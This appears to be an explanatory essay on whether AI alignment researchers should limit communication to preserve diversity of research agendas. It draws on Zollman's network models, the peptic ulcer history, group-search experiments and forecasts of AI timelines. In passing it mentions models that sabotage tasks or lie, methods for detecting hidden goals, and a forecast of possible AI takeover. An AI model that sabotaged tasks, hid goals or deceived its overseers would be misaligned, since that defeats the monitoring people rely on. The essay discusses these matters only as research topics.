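# Keeping alignment researchers independent of one another: the practices and what network models say about them

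## The four practices and the model used to judge them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even when those systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. They disagree about how to do this, and their work divides into research agendas, each based on one account of what makes AI systems safe and how to achieve that. Some researchers try to understand a model's internal computations well enough to detect dangerous goals (interpretability). Others train models on human judgments of their answers, or look for a mathematical theory of what an agent is. Nobody knows which agendas will work for much more capable systems. Engineered independence is any deliberate arrangement that reduces how much alignment researchers influence one another's beliefs or choice of work.

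The case for keeping researchers independent starts from a worry that a small field can abandon a good research agenda even when everyone in it responds sensibly to the evidence they have. Suppose a researcher tries a new way of detecting deception in language models, and it fails on the first two models because of an unnoticed flaw in the test data. In a large, scattered field, some groups would never hear of the failure and would try the method anyway. In a small field whose members read the same posts and apply to the same funders, everyone hears within a week, funders give the next round of grants to other work, and no one runs the test that would have exposed the flaw.

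How well alignment research fits that description is partly guesswork. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, describes an AI safety policy world that developed with money from very few funders, chiefly the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and for a time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he blames that history for its uniform outlook. He is writing about policy organizations, though, not technical research. On the technical side, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI companies increasingly do safety work that academics might once have done. A speaker in *Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, an older discussion, thought that few people reached the field except through the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the book *Superintelligence*, but warned that this was only an impression. All of this is evidence of concentration, but it does not show that the field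 has ever dropped a good agenda for a bad reason. Such a loss would be hard to detect, since an abandoned agenda produces no further results.

### Four practices

The easiest practice, which needs no institution, is for a researcher to work out a position before reading what colleagues have concluded. The aim is to form an inside view, a judgment reached from one's own model of how things work, rather than to defer, which means adopting a conclusion because others hold it. Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022), suggests opening a blank document, setting a timer for an hour and writing out the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on, along with counterarguments. The interviewer in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) similarly asked safety researchers to answer from their internal model of the world and avoid deferring to others.

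Funders can also support researchers outside the main groups, who lack a post at a leading lab, a well-known mentor or an agenda that senior figures endorse. A typical grant would pay a mathematician to develop a theory of agency that no AI company is hiring for. Nanda argues that basically every safety researcher with an idea for an agenda should get funding, even when Nanda himself thinks the agenda is worthless.

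In structured adversarial review, appointed critics attack a research agenda under rules the parties agree on in advance. The rules set who the critics are, what they must examine, and how the agenda's proponents must answer. Alignment already has plenty of unstructured adversarial review. When OpenAI published a page on its approach to safety and alignment, it asked for feedback from people who disagreed. One reply was *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, though the piece gives only its author's views. The critic objected to OpenAI's strategy and its communication, calling its messaging on the expected pace of progress confusing. A structured review of the same page would have had an appointed critic and required OpenAI to reply point by point.

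Delayed disclosure means that researchers delay sharing a finished result for an agreed time so that others can complete their own work without knowing it. For example, two teams testing whether a monitor can catch a model that sabotages its task might agree to share nothing with each other until both have written up their findings. Withholding a result because it could help someone build a dangerous system is instead a security measure, which could make sense even if independence had no value.

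### Evidence, judgment and choice of work

"Independence" can mean three things here, which are easily confused. Two researchers have independent evidence when the errors in one's data do not recur in the other's, because they ran separate experiments on separate models with separate test sets. They have independent judgment when neither reached a conclusion by adopting the other's, even if both read the same data. They make different choices of work when they work on different agendas, whatever they believe.

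Any one of these practices can occur without the others. Ten researchers may each decide alone what to work on and all conclude that interpretability is the most promising choice. Their judgments are independent, but they all work on the same problem. Two labs may test the same method on separate models, which gives them independent evidence, and then both accept a senior colleague's interpretation of the results.

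A toy example from Nanda shows how people can do different work without judging independently. Ten good safety researchers all believe different things, and a newcomer with no way to choose among them should give each view a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.1. Nanda nonetheless advises the newcomer to pick one researcher at random, adopt that person's views in full and start working on their agenda. Even if only one of the ten is right, he argues, commitment has the higher expected value, because someone working within a single framework gets much more done. If a hundred newcomers followed this advice, about ten would join each agenda, but none would have independently judged which agenda is correct.

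The four practices act on different things. A grant to an outsider changes what the outsider works on, though the recipient may still agree with the mainstream about nearly everything. Thinking before reading protects judgment but may not change anyone's work. Delayed disclosure temporarily keeps two teams from influencing each other's experiments and interpretations, though both may be studying the same method. Adversarial review, unlike the other three, increases contact, because a critic has to study the agenda closely, but it limits the pressure on the critic to agree. An argument for varied work therefore supports outside funding directly, but needs further steps to support delayed disclosure.

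### The bandit model

Much of the formal argument about how closely researchers should be connected uses a model from economics. Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, studied people who do not know what their actions will pay and who learn from their own experience and that of their neighbors. Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied their model to scientists. The agents face a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates they can learn only by trying them. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.)

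There are two options, an old one and a new one. The old option pays m on average. The new one pays h on average if it is better than the old and l if it is worse, so l < m < h. The agents know all three numbers but not whether the new option is better, and each holds a credence c that it is. Each round runs as follows.

1. Each agent picks the option that looks best at that moment. That is the new one if c·h + (1 − c)·l is greater than m, and otherwise the old one. If h and l lie equally far from m, the rule comes down to whether c is above one half.
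2. Each agent receives a payoff with a random element, so a good option can look bad for a while.
3. Each agent sees their own result and the results of the agents they have links to in a network.
4. Each agent updates by Bayes' rule. After evidence E, the new credence is c·P(E | better) divided by c·P(E | better) + (1 − c)·P(E | worse). Payoffs from the old option are equally likely either way, so they leave c where it was.

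In Zollman's simulations, the new option is better, but the agents don't know this and start with random credences. A run ends when every agent chooses the old option or when every agent's credence that the new one is better exceeds 0.9999.

Most of the model's interesting behavior comes from its choice rule. Agents test only the option they think best and never try the other just to learn about it. Evidence about the new option therefore comes only from agents who already favor it. Once the last of them gives up on it, no new evidence can arrive to change anyone's mind.

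Zollman illustrates this with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, whose credences that a new treatment beats the standard one are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. C and D try the new treatment. It is better, but each gets a discouraging result, which has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, so two multiply them by 4/9. After all four researchers hear both results, their credences are about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so no one tries the new treatment again. This doesn't require extreme bad luck, since a better treatment produces two such results with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

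That outcome is premature convergence, in which the group settles on one option before testing the better one enough. If D had known only her own result, her credence would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another trial. Zollman cautions that no general lesson follows from one constructed example.

The network determines whose results D sees. In a complete network everyone sees everyone else's results, as the four researchers did. In a sparse network each member sees the results of only a few others. Zollman's standard sparse network is a cycle, a circle of agents each linked only to the two on either side. A cycle of ten agents has 10 of the 45 possible links. He also uses a wheel, which is a cycle with one member linked to everybody. Bala and Goyal included a group of agents whose results everyone sees and called it the "royal family". In alignment, the closest counterpart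 would be a lab or a writer whose results the whole field reads.

A community wants to pass through a state called transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes it as parallel exploration of rival theories that lasts long enough for the community to find the best one and converge on it. The definition includes convergence because a community that never settles keeps working on inferior theories. Zollman's claim that a sparser network can help a community reach the right answer, though more slowly, is now known as the Zollman effect.

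Two features of the model limit how well it applies to alignment research. First, agents share results but not opinions, and they infer nothing from which option a neighbor picks. The model therefore cannot represent deference, such as a student joining an agenda because respected people work on it. Models of information cascades, in which people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them, come closer. Second, an agent's credence alone determines what it works on, so two agents can do different work only if they believe different things. In reality, a funder can pay people who agree to do different work, but the basic model includes no funders or critics.

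The other limit is the model's assumption that agents learn from observed payoffs, which looks doubtful for alignment. Zollman considers this assumption harmless, because a payoff can stand for any experimental outcome. He admits that two others are less innocent, namely that one option has a well-known payoff and that the other has only a few possible payoffs, all of them known. He reports that a model without these two leads to similar conclusions, and later versions let agents be unsure about both options. Bala and Goyal compared their agents to farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed, and a farmer can weigh the harvest. A safety team that sees an AI model behave well in testing does not learn from this how it would behave where it could do real damage, and supporters of two agendas may disagree about whether the same experiment was a success.

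### Landscape search

Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of the field, treats landscape search as the other main way to model a community looking for answers. Agents choose among hundreds or thousands of related options, each represented as a point on a landscape whose height is the option's payoff. On a smooth landscape with one peak, anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A rugged landscape has many peaks, and a climber who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low one. In a common version, each option is a string of zeros and ones, and a setting controls how much each digit's contribution to the payoff depends on the other digits, and so how rugged the landscape is. An agent either changes one digit and keeps the change if it helps, or copies a neighbor who is doing better. An alignment method can be read the same way, as a combination of training procedure,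 oversight scheme and safety tests, where changing any one part makes the method worse but changing all three together would make it better. In the bandit model, premature convergence means that the group gives up on a rival option it has tried, whereas here it means that everyone has copied their way onto the same low peak, and possibly no one has ever tried the options on the higher one.

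## The case for limiting communication

The argument for limiting communication in a research field is strongest when everyone is honest, shares results quickly and reasons correctly from what they hear. Each researcher gains by seeing one more set of results, but the group can still lose if a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once and leads them all to stop their experiments.

### A worked example

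Suppose there are two methods for catching a language model that lies. Method A is well understood and works 50% of the time. Method B is new and works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true rate is 60%, but nobody knows that. Three researchers start with credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 that B is better, and each keeps testing B as long as their credence stays above 0.5.

Each researcher runs ten trials. A success is 1.5 times as likely if B is the better method (0.6/0.4), and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if B is the worse one. Getting k successes in n trials therefore multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5^(2k − n). The three researchers see 3, 5 and 4 successes, so their multipliers are about 0.20, 1 and 0.44. Their combined 12 successes in 30 trials give a multiplier of 1.5^(−6), or about 0.09.

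| Starting credence | Successes in 10 trials | Credence from own trials alone | Credence after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

If the three researchers pool their results, they all drop B permanently. If they keep their results to themselves, only the first gives up on B, and the other two continue testing it. Suppose those two then get six successes in ten in each of the next three rounds, which is the average for a method that works 60 percent of the time. When all three then compare all their results, including the bad first round, their credences are 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98.

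The researchers do have to talk in the end. Otherwise the first would stay at 0.23 and use the worse method for good.

With the starting credences in this example, pooling results ends all work on B after one round if 13 or fewer of the 30 trials succeed, which happens about 5 percent of the time. If the researchers don't share results, all work on B ends after one round only if all three are unlucky separately, and the probability of that is about 1 in 2,000.

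### Zollman's simulations

Zollman checked whether the same thing happens when the results aren't picked by hand. He ran the bandit model 10,000 times for each network, in groups of up to about a dozen agents. At every size he tried, the cycle reached the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. He warns against reading much into the absolute success rates, which depend on the payoffs the modeler chooses. In one example, ten agents each run 1,000 trials a round on a new treatment that works with probability 0.501, against 0.5 for the old one. A complete network then reaches the right answer about 89 percent of the time and a cycle about 97 percent.

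The complete network has no central member, yet it does worse than the wheel, which has one, so the harm does not depend on having one very influential member like Bala and Goyal's royal family. Zollman also ran every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, density (the share of possible links that exist) predicted success better than any other common measure, and inequality in the number of links did not correlate with success. For alignment, this means that reducing the influence of one famous lab would not help if its readers all began to follow one another instead.

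To see why density does harm, Zollman compared the complete six-agent network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results for the new option, about four times as many agents switched options in the complete network. When only one agent was still testing the new option, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have no testers left a round later. Only one new result arrives in either case, so the difference must come from what the agents already believe. Credences in the complete network are closer to one half, so a single bad result is enough to change which option the agents choose.

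Sparse networks take longer to succeed, often much longer. Success rates for the six-agent networks all fell between 80 and 90 percent, but the average time to success ranged from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds. Sometimes a slightly more reliable network was much slower. As groups grew, complete networks became faster, but cycles and wheels became slower. If the old option really is better, every network eventually settles on it, so limiting communication causes delay without improving accuracy.

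In 2010 Zollman published a second set of simulations in which agents no longer knew how well the old option worked and had to estimate the success rates of both options, which were now 0.5 and 0.499. Agents again ran 1,000 trials a round, and Zollman checked after 10,000 rounds whether every agent had settled on the better option. The cycle again beat the wheel, and the wheel beat the complete network.

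This version also let him vary how stubborn the agents were. An agent's opinion of each option is stored as two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of successes and failures already seen. The estimated success rate is α/(α + β), and after s successes in n trials it becomes (α + s)/(α + β + n). An agent who starts with α = β = 2 and then sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials lowers the estimate from 0.5 to 0.48. One who starts with α = β = 2,000 and sees the same results lowers it only to 0.496.

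In the first runs, Zollman drew α and β at random from between 0 and 4, so that a single round of results would outweigh them. He then raised the upper limit for groups of seven agents. Little changed with a limit of 1,000. At around 3,000 the three networks did about equally well, and at higher limits the order reversed, with the complete network clearly the best. Agents with such strong starting opinions kept testing an option after poor results, so they no longer needed protection from one another's findings. They did badly in the sparse networks because too little evidence reached them to overcome those opinions, and many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

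Sparse communication and stubbornness are therefore substitutes, and a community with both does worse than a community with only one. Alignment researchers who have spent years on one agenda may already be stubborn enough that cutting their access to other people's results would do harm, though nobody seems to have measured how stubborn they are.

### Peptic ulcers

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer disease. In 1875 two bacteriologists, Bottcher and Letulle, proposed that bacteria cause ulcers, and others began to blame excess acid at almost the same time. Both ideas had supporters for decades. Several researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of humans and animals before 1900, and from 1915 doctors had some success relieving symptoms with antacids.

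In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis. But Palmer had used a Gram stain, which shows the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. A silver stain shows it well, but researchers in the 1950s used silver stains mainly on nerve tissue, so it would have been an odd choice. Robin Warren used one and saw the bacteria in 1979. When he and Barry Marshall reported the discovery, colleagues who trusted Palmer's study rejected their finding. Marshall eventually drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two men won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

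In Zollman's view, Palmer's study was too influential, and medicine spent about thirty years on an inferior treatment as a result. He finds no sign of misconduct. The study was large and careful, and a reader in 1954 had good reason to believe it. Wu and O'Connor (2021), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise suggest that researchers who had not heard of Palmer's work might have kept looking for bacteria and confirmed the right theory sooner.

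The history fits the model less neatly than this suggests. In the bandit model, misleading results come from chance, and more trials correct them. But Palmer's error came from his stain, and another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have repeated it. Someone had to look in a different way. Keeping more people at work on bacteria would have made that more likely, but only indirectly.

John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. The field would have done better to hear less about Palmer and more about Lykoudis. A general rule for limiting communication could not have achieved this, because nobody knew at the time which of the two was right.

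### Searching a landscape

In a landscape search, communication does harm in another way. Suppose a safety method has three parts, each of which a lab can include (1) or leave out (0). Two teams start at 000, which scores 4. One adds the first part and reaches 100, which scores 6. The other adds the third part and reaches 001, which scores 5. If they compare notes, the second team copies the first, because 100 is the best method found so far. If changing any one part of 100 lowers the score, both teams stop there. But 011 scores 9, and the second team was one step away from it. If that team had worked alone a little longer, it could have found 011 and passed it on. The teams miss it even though neither had misleading evidence.

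Lazer and Friedman simulated searches of this kind in 2007. According to Wu and O'Connor's summary, agents in less connected networks tended to find better solutions but took longer. Well-connected groups improved faster at first because good solutions spread quickly, but then they stopped improving.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the idea on 144 students in Montpellier, in groups of six. Each player had 72 tries at developing a remedy for a virtual virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. Two of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1, and each opened a separate path of improvements, from A1 to A2 and A3 or from B1 to B2 and B3. The next improvement required both A3 and B3, so a group that put all its effort into one path could not reach it.

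In twelve of the groups, after every try, players saw what all five others had made. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs. For the first 36 tries, these players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players took turns visiting another pair for three tries and then returning to their own.

| Outcome | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
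| Found A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| Found B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Found both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, but their remedies stopped improving after 35 tries on average. In almost 70 percent of cases, players copied a useful new ingredient within two tries of its discovery.

This is good evidence that full sharing can make real people perform worse on this type of task. But the task favored separation, because Derex and Boyd designed it so that progress would eventually require two lines of work. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, more connected groups did better on a rugged landscape. Derex and Boyd say the results differ because players in that experiment could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a low peak could still leave it.

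Isolation also produced variety only by luck. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. If each pair had chosen by coin toss, this would happen in a quarter of groups, or three in twelve. An organizer could have prevented those failures by assigning each pair a path.

Too little contact can be as bad as too much. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) concludes that intermediate levels of fragmentation work best. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that groups with too few links fail to combine what they have found separately. Players in the laboratory could also learn a colleague's recipe instantly and perfectly, but Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory risk losing skills altogether. Still, the bandit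 and landscape results are part of a wider pattern. Angere and Olsson (2016) review four studies from fields including social psychology and economics, and report that dense communication hurt group performance in a wide range of cases.

### How alignment and effective altruism writers use the idea

A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, compares free communication to interbreeding. Two species of palm on a Pacific island descend from one ancestor. While all the trees pollinated one another, none could adapt fully to one type of soil, because their offspring might land on another. Once some trees began to flower at a different time, each group bred mostly within itself and could specialize. The commenter thinks effective altruists resemble the original palms because they read the same forums, attend the same conferences and try to keep up with all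 the new jargon, partly for fear of looking ignorant. This leaves them less time and curiosity for their own specialty. The commenter grants that wide communication also guards against echo chambers and duplicated work.

Wu and O'Connor trace research on landscapes back to the biologist Sewall Wright, who pointed out in 1932 that partly isolated groups within a population preserve a variety of adaptations.

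The commenter calls the idea more general than the Zollman effect and only loosely related to it. The two support different policies. The palms grow on different soils, so the best outcome is two species that stay apart. In Zollman's model, one option is better for everyone, and separation helps only if it is temporary. The comment is a reasonable argument for specialists to ignore most of what their community writes, but it gives no reason to think that sharing results leads a field to the wrong answer.

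Writers on alignment make similar arguments from experience. One objects to the advice that researchers in a field without a shared framework should spend much of their time explaining their approaches to one another. This writer argues that a field does not acquire a framework by spreading ideas until everyone agrees on a weighted average of them. Another compares researchers to search programs that explore a large space in parallel, each of which must run for a while before it produces anything useful. On this view, a new idea needs protection at first because its early results will be poor even if the idea is good.

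Other alignment researchers are not persuaded by the case for variety. In *a quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, one contributor describes how three researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano, started from very different places and arrived at basically the same question about what abstraction is. If each of them finds that work the most promising, the contributor would rather they continue with it than switch for the sake of variety. Zollman could partly agree, because agreement among people who reached a question separately is stronger evidence than agreement among people who had all read the same post. But if they all work on that question, nobody is left to test the alternatives.

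### What the argument needs

Limiting communication helps only if the problem is hard, meaning that a good option often looks bad. If method B worked with probability 0.9 or 0.1 instead of 0.6 or 0.4, and 0.9 were the truth, the chance that 30 pooled trials would turn all three researchers against it would be less than one in a hundred million, so they could share everything with almost no risk. With success rates of 0.501 and 0.5, by contrast, 1,000 trials of the better treatment produce on average one more success than 1,000 trials of the worse one, while chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. The Zollman effect occurs in problems of the second kind, and Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) show in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that it disappears under many changes to the model's parameters.

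The argument also depends on researchers choosing their work according to what they currently believe. Zollman defends this assumption because tenure, grants and prizes reward present success. Researchers also have a reason to leave unpromising options to others, since they learn as much from a colleague's failed experiment as from their own without having to run it. If everyone reasons this way, nobody runs the experiment. But the assumption fails as soon as someone tests B regardless of the odds. In the worked example, suppose that all three researchers have pooled their results and given up on B, and a funder pays a fourth to run three more batches of ten trials. With average luck, those batches bring the others back to exactly 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and they start testing B again without anyone having withheld results.

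Even when researchers follow their beliefs, at least one has to start out in favor of the new option. Three isolated researchers who all begin with a credence of 0.4 will never try B. Limited communication can protect a minority view only if one already exists, and a field where newcomers all learn from the same few texts may have few minority views.

The community must also be able to wait. With average luck in the first round, 18 successes in 30 trials, pooling would take the three researchers to 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 at once. Working alone with the same luck, each would need three rounds to reach those levels. If a round of testing takes six months, separation delays them by a year, whether or not the early results would have misled them. A field with decades to find the right method can accept that delay. Alignment researchers who expect to need an answer within two or three years would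 give up a large part of their remaining time to guard against a mistake that, in this example, pooling causes in the first round about one time in twenty.

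## The case for open communication

Supporters of open communication can accept Zollman's simulations as he reported them. Rosenstock and colleagues reran them and also found that sparse networks did better at his settings. When they varied the settings, the sparse networks lost their advantage in accuracy over most of the range they tried but were still slower.

### Where the Zollman effect disappears

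Rosenstock and colleagues compared the cycle with the complete network, running at least 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied how much better the new option is, how many trials each agent runs per round, and how many agents there are.

In Zollman's standard case of ten agents with 1,000 trials each and a success rate of 0.501, the cycle is about eight percentage points more reliable than the complete network. If the new option's success rate is 0.51, the gap falls below two points, and from 0.525 upward it is zero. Zollman had written that the networks rank the same whatever the payoffs. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the ranking reverse, so a difference too small to detect may remain, but they think it is more accurate to say that the cycle has no advantage in much of the range.

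A short calculation shows why. Suppose that five of the ten agents are testing the new option, which gives 5,000 trials a round.

| Success rate of the new option | Chance that fewer than half the trials succeed |
|---|---|
| 0.501 | 44% |
| 0.51 | 8% |
| 0.525 | 0.02% |

At 0.501, a round's pooled results are almost as likely to discourage the agents as to encourage them, but at 0.525 misleading rounds are so rare that a sparse network has almost nothing to protect against.

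Larger batches of trials also shrink the effect. Agents need about the same total evidence to settle however it is divided, so small batches do harm by making agents reconsider more often. An agent who decides again after every ten trials will meet many short unlucky runs and may give up during one. A research field that reassesses its agendas after every new paper faces a similar risk. It could protect itself by waiting for more results before deciding, without restricting who reads what.

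In a large community, the complete network is almost as reliable as the cycle and much faster. With 100 agents and a success rate of 0.501, the complete network succeeds 99.12 percent of the time and takes 20 rounds on average, while the cycle succeeds 100 percent of the time and takes 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues explain that larger groups do better because they produce more data each round. It probably also helps that they are more likely to include a very confident agent, one that will usually keep testing through a bad round. If starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the most confident of ten agents starts at about 0.91 on average, and the most confident of a hundred at about 0.99.

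The complete network can do better than the cycle if the agents behave differently. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated groups of eight agents who sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. Agents in the cycle earned more than those in the complete network when they did this 5 percent of the time, but less when they did it 35 percent of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues found that both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize. They also cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some agents only want to win others over to their view, and more connected networks did better there too. That model may be relevant to alignment, where some of the evidence comes from companies with products to sell. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

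Rosenstock and colleagues doubt that anyone can say which of these cases a real community is in. The models leave out so much that nobody knows which model fits a given community, let alone which settings. The size of the Zollman effect also depends on how much better the better option is, and a community still comparing the options doesn't know that.

Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to advise less communication when good data are scarce, since that tells researchers to look at even less of the data. They would prefer that some researchers keep testing options that look unpromising, or that the field demand more evidence before it drops an option. Both measures prevent a hasty decision while letting everyone use all the results. They don't dismiss the effect, though. They mention two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence of a similar effect, and conclude only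 that their own results should lower confidence in its importance "to some degree".

### When the evidence consists of arguments

Rosenstock and colleagues still thought that good science needs transient diversity, since this held in every model they discussed. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues, in *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* (2019), built a different kind of model in which diversity and success often do not occur together.

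Their agents explore three rival theories, each made up of 85 arguments. An argument is a hypothesis with a study behind it, and it can attack an argument in another theory, for example by exposing a flaw in a rival's experiment. An attacked argument counts as defended if its own theory contains a successful answer. One of the three theories is the best because it has an answer to every attack once the agents have explored everything. Early on it may look poor, since agents may have found the attacks but not the answers. In alignment, critics might report that a method for detecting hidden goals fails on certain models, and its supporters might find a year later that the critics' test was at fault.

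The agents work in groups of five. One representative of each group exchanges recent findings with other groups through a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. Agents regularly compare the theories and may switch from one to another. Borg and colleagues tried four rules for comparing theories, including one based on the number of defended arguments in a theory and another based on the share of its arguments that are undefended.

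In the scenarios Borg and colleagues explored, the complete network was more successful and faster than less connected networks. Diversity, measured as the share of rounds in which the agents disagreed, had no simple relation to success. When agents counted defended arguments on a difficult problem, success peaked twice, once with almost no disagreement and once with disagreement in 70 to 80 percent of rounds. When they used the share of undefended arguments, success declined slowly as disagreement increased. Borg and colleagues also tested cautious agents, which switched theories only after a rival theory had looked clearly better ten times. Caution helped only in complete networks whose agents counted defended arguments, and otherwise made no difference or did harm.

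Part of the complete network's advantage comes from the assumption that representatives pass on only recent findings, so a group that misses one may never hear of it. This would matter little in Zollman's model, where any batch of trials is informative about the whole option. In this model, a group that has heard an objection but not the answer to it will misjudge the theory. Disputes about alignment agendas often depend on particular objections of this sort, which is a reason to take the model seriously. But its agents can change theories without effort or expense. Borg and colleagues point out that real researchers would have to learn new background material and perhaps buy new equipment, and that caution would look better if the model included these demands.

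### The Mason and Watts experiment

The main experimental evidence for well-connected groups comes from Mason and Watts, in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012). They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a map for good places to drill for oil. In each of 15 rounds, players picked a point, learned what it earned, and could see where three other players had drilled and what they had earned. Mason and Watts arranged the groups in eight networks, in which the average distance between two players ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 steps. Groups in networks with shorter paths earned more, even though the maps were of a type thought to favor networks that spread information more slowly.

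The experiment didn't test whether a group should have more links or fewer, because every player had exactly three neighbors and all eight networks therefore had 24 links. The networks differed in who was linked to whom, and in the long-path networks a player's neighbors were also more often linked to each other. The result therefore supports arranging a group's links so that news travels far.

A group's average earnings rise when it spreads a fairly good solution quickly. But Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, note that Mason and Watts found no significant difference in how likely groups were to find the best point on the map. For alignment, the chance of finding the best point is arguably the more important measure, because everyone can later adopt a method that one team discovers.

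Slower networks had performed better in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, and the way people copy may explain the conflict. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents on a rugged landscape, using Mason and Watts's eight networks and two others. Each agent looked at three contacts. When agents copied the best performer of the three, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did, slower networks performed better. When they copied the most common solution, faster networks performed better, because agents took up new solutions less readily and continued to explore. Mason and Watts's players seem to have behaved more like the agents that copied the most common solution, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbors already had.

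*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on whether people copy one another or collaborate. In its simulations, slower networks did better when agents mainly copied, and highly connected ones did better when agents mainly combined their skills to find solutions that none could have found alone. Alignment researchers do both. They copy when a team reads about another lab's monitoring method and adopts it, and they collaborate when a theorist and an experimenter design a test together. A rule that kept the theorist and experimenter apart would prevent them from designing that test.

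*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reran the drilling game with 16 copies of an open-weight OpenAI language model on each of the eight networks. By default, the choice of network made no significant difference to earnings, and the agents tended to start at the center of the map. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents to choose their first point at random, groups on networks with shorter paths between agents earned significantly more. Adding the sentence raised earnings by over three times the difference between the best and worst networks. The experiment tested only one model on one task, but it suggests that where searchers start can matter much more than how they are linked.

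### The argument from time

Even where a sparse network is more accurate, it may reach an answer too late. If a round of research takes a week, then on average the complete network of 100 agents takes about five months to reach an answer, and the cycle takes about 38 years.

Some forecasters think alignment researchers have very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless AI companies deliberately slow down substantially. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone for research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR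 that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. They think companies are not on track to align such a system, and they call for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

Other forecasters disagree about the dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to skeptics.

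The argument for open communication doesn't depend on the earliest of these dates being right. With ten agents, the complete network succeeds 89 percent of the time and the cycle 97 percent. If the complete network always finishes in time, the cycle misses the deadline with probability q, and a late answer is worthless, then the cycle delivers a useful right answer with probability 0.97 × (1 − q), which is below 0.89 once q exceeds about 8 percent. With 100 agents, the break-even point is below 1 percent. This calculation somewhat understates the cycle's value, since part of a community that hasn't yet settled may already be using the better method at the deadline.

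Agents in the basic model never return to an option they have all abandoned. The calculation therefore already includes the risk that a field drops the right agenda and has no time to return to it, so this risk is not an additional argument against open communication when the deadline is short.

If AI speeds up alignment experiments too, more rounds will fit into the time left, and a network's slowness will matter less. But each round will probably also bring in more data, and more data shrinks the Zollman effect.

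### Insularity

Time pressure helps explain why AI safety research became so closed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Many safety researchers skip formal peer review and post their work on preprint servers or LessWrong, an online forum. According to Transformer, this work gets quick and detailed discussion, but mostly within a small circle.

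People inside that circle have a lot of contact with one another. Transformer describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and organizations that share staff. Since January 2024, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million to groups working on transformative AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. People in the circle have much less contact with outsiders. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in mainstream machine learning venues was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

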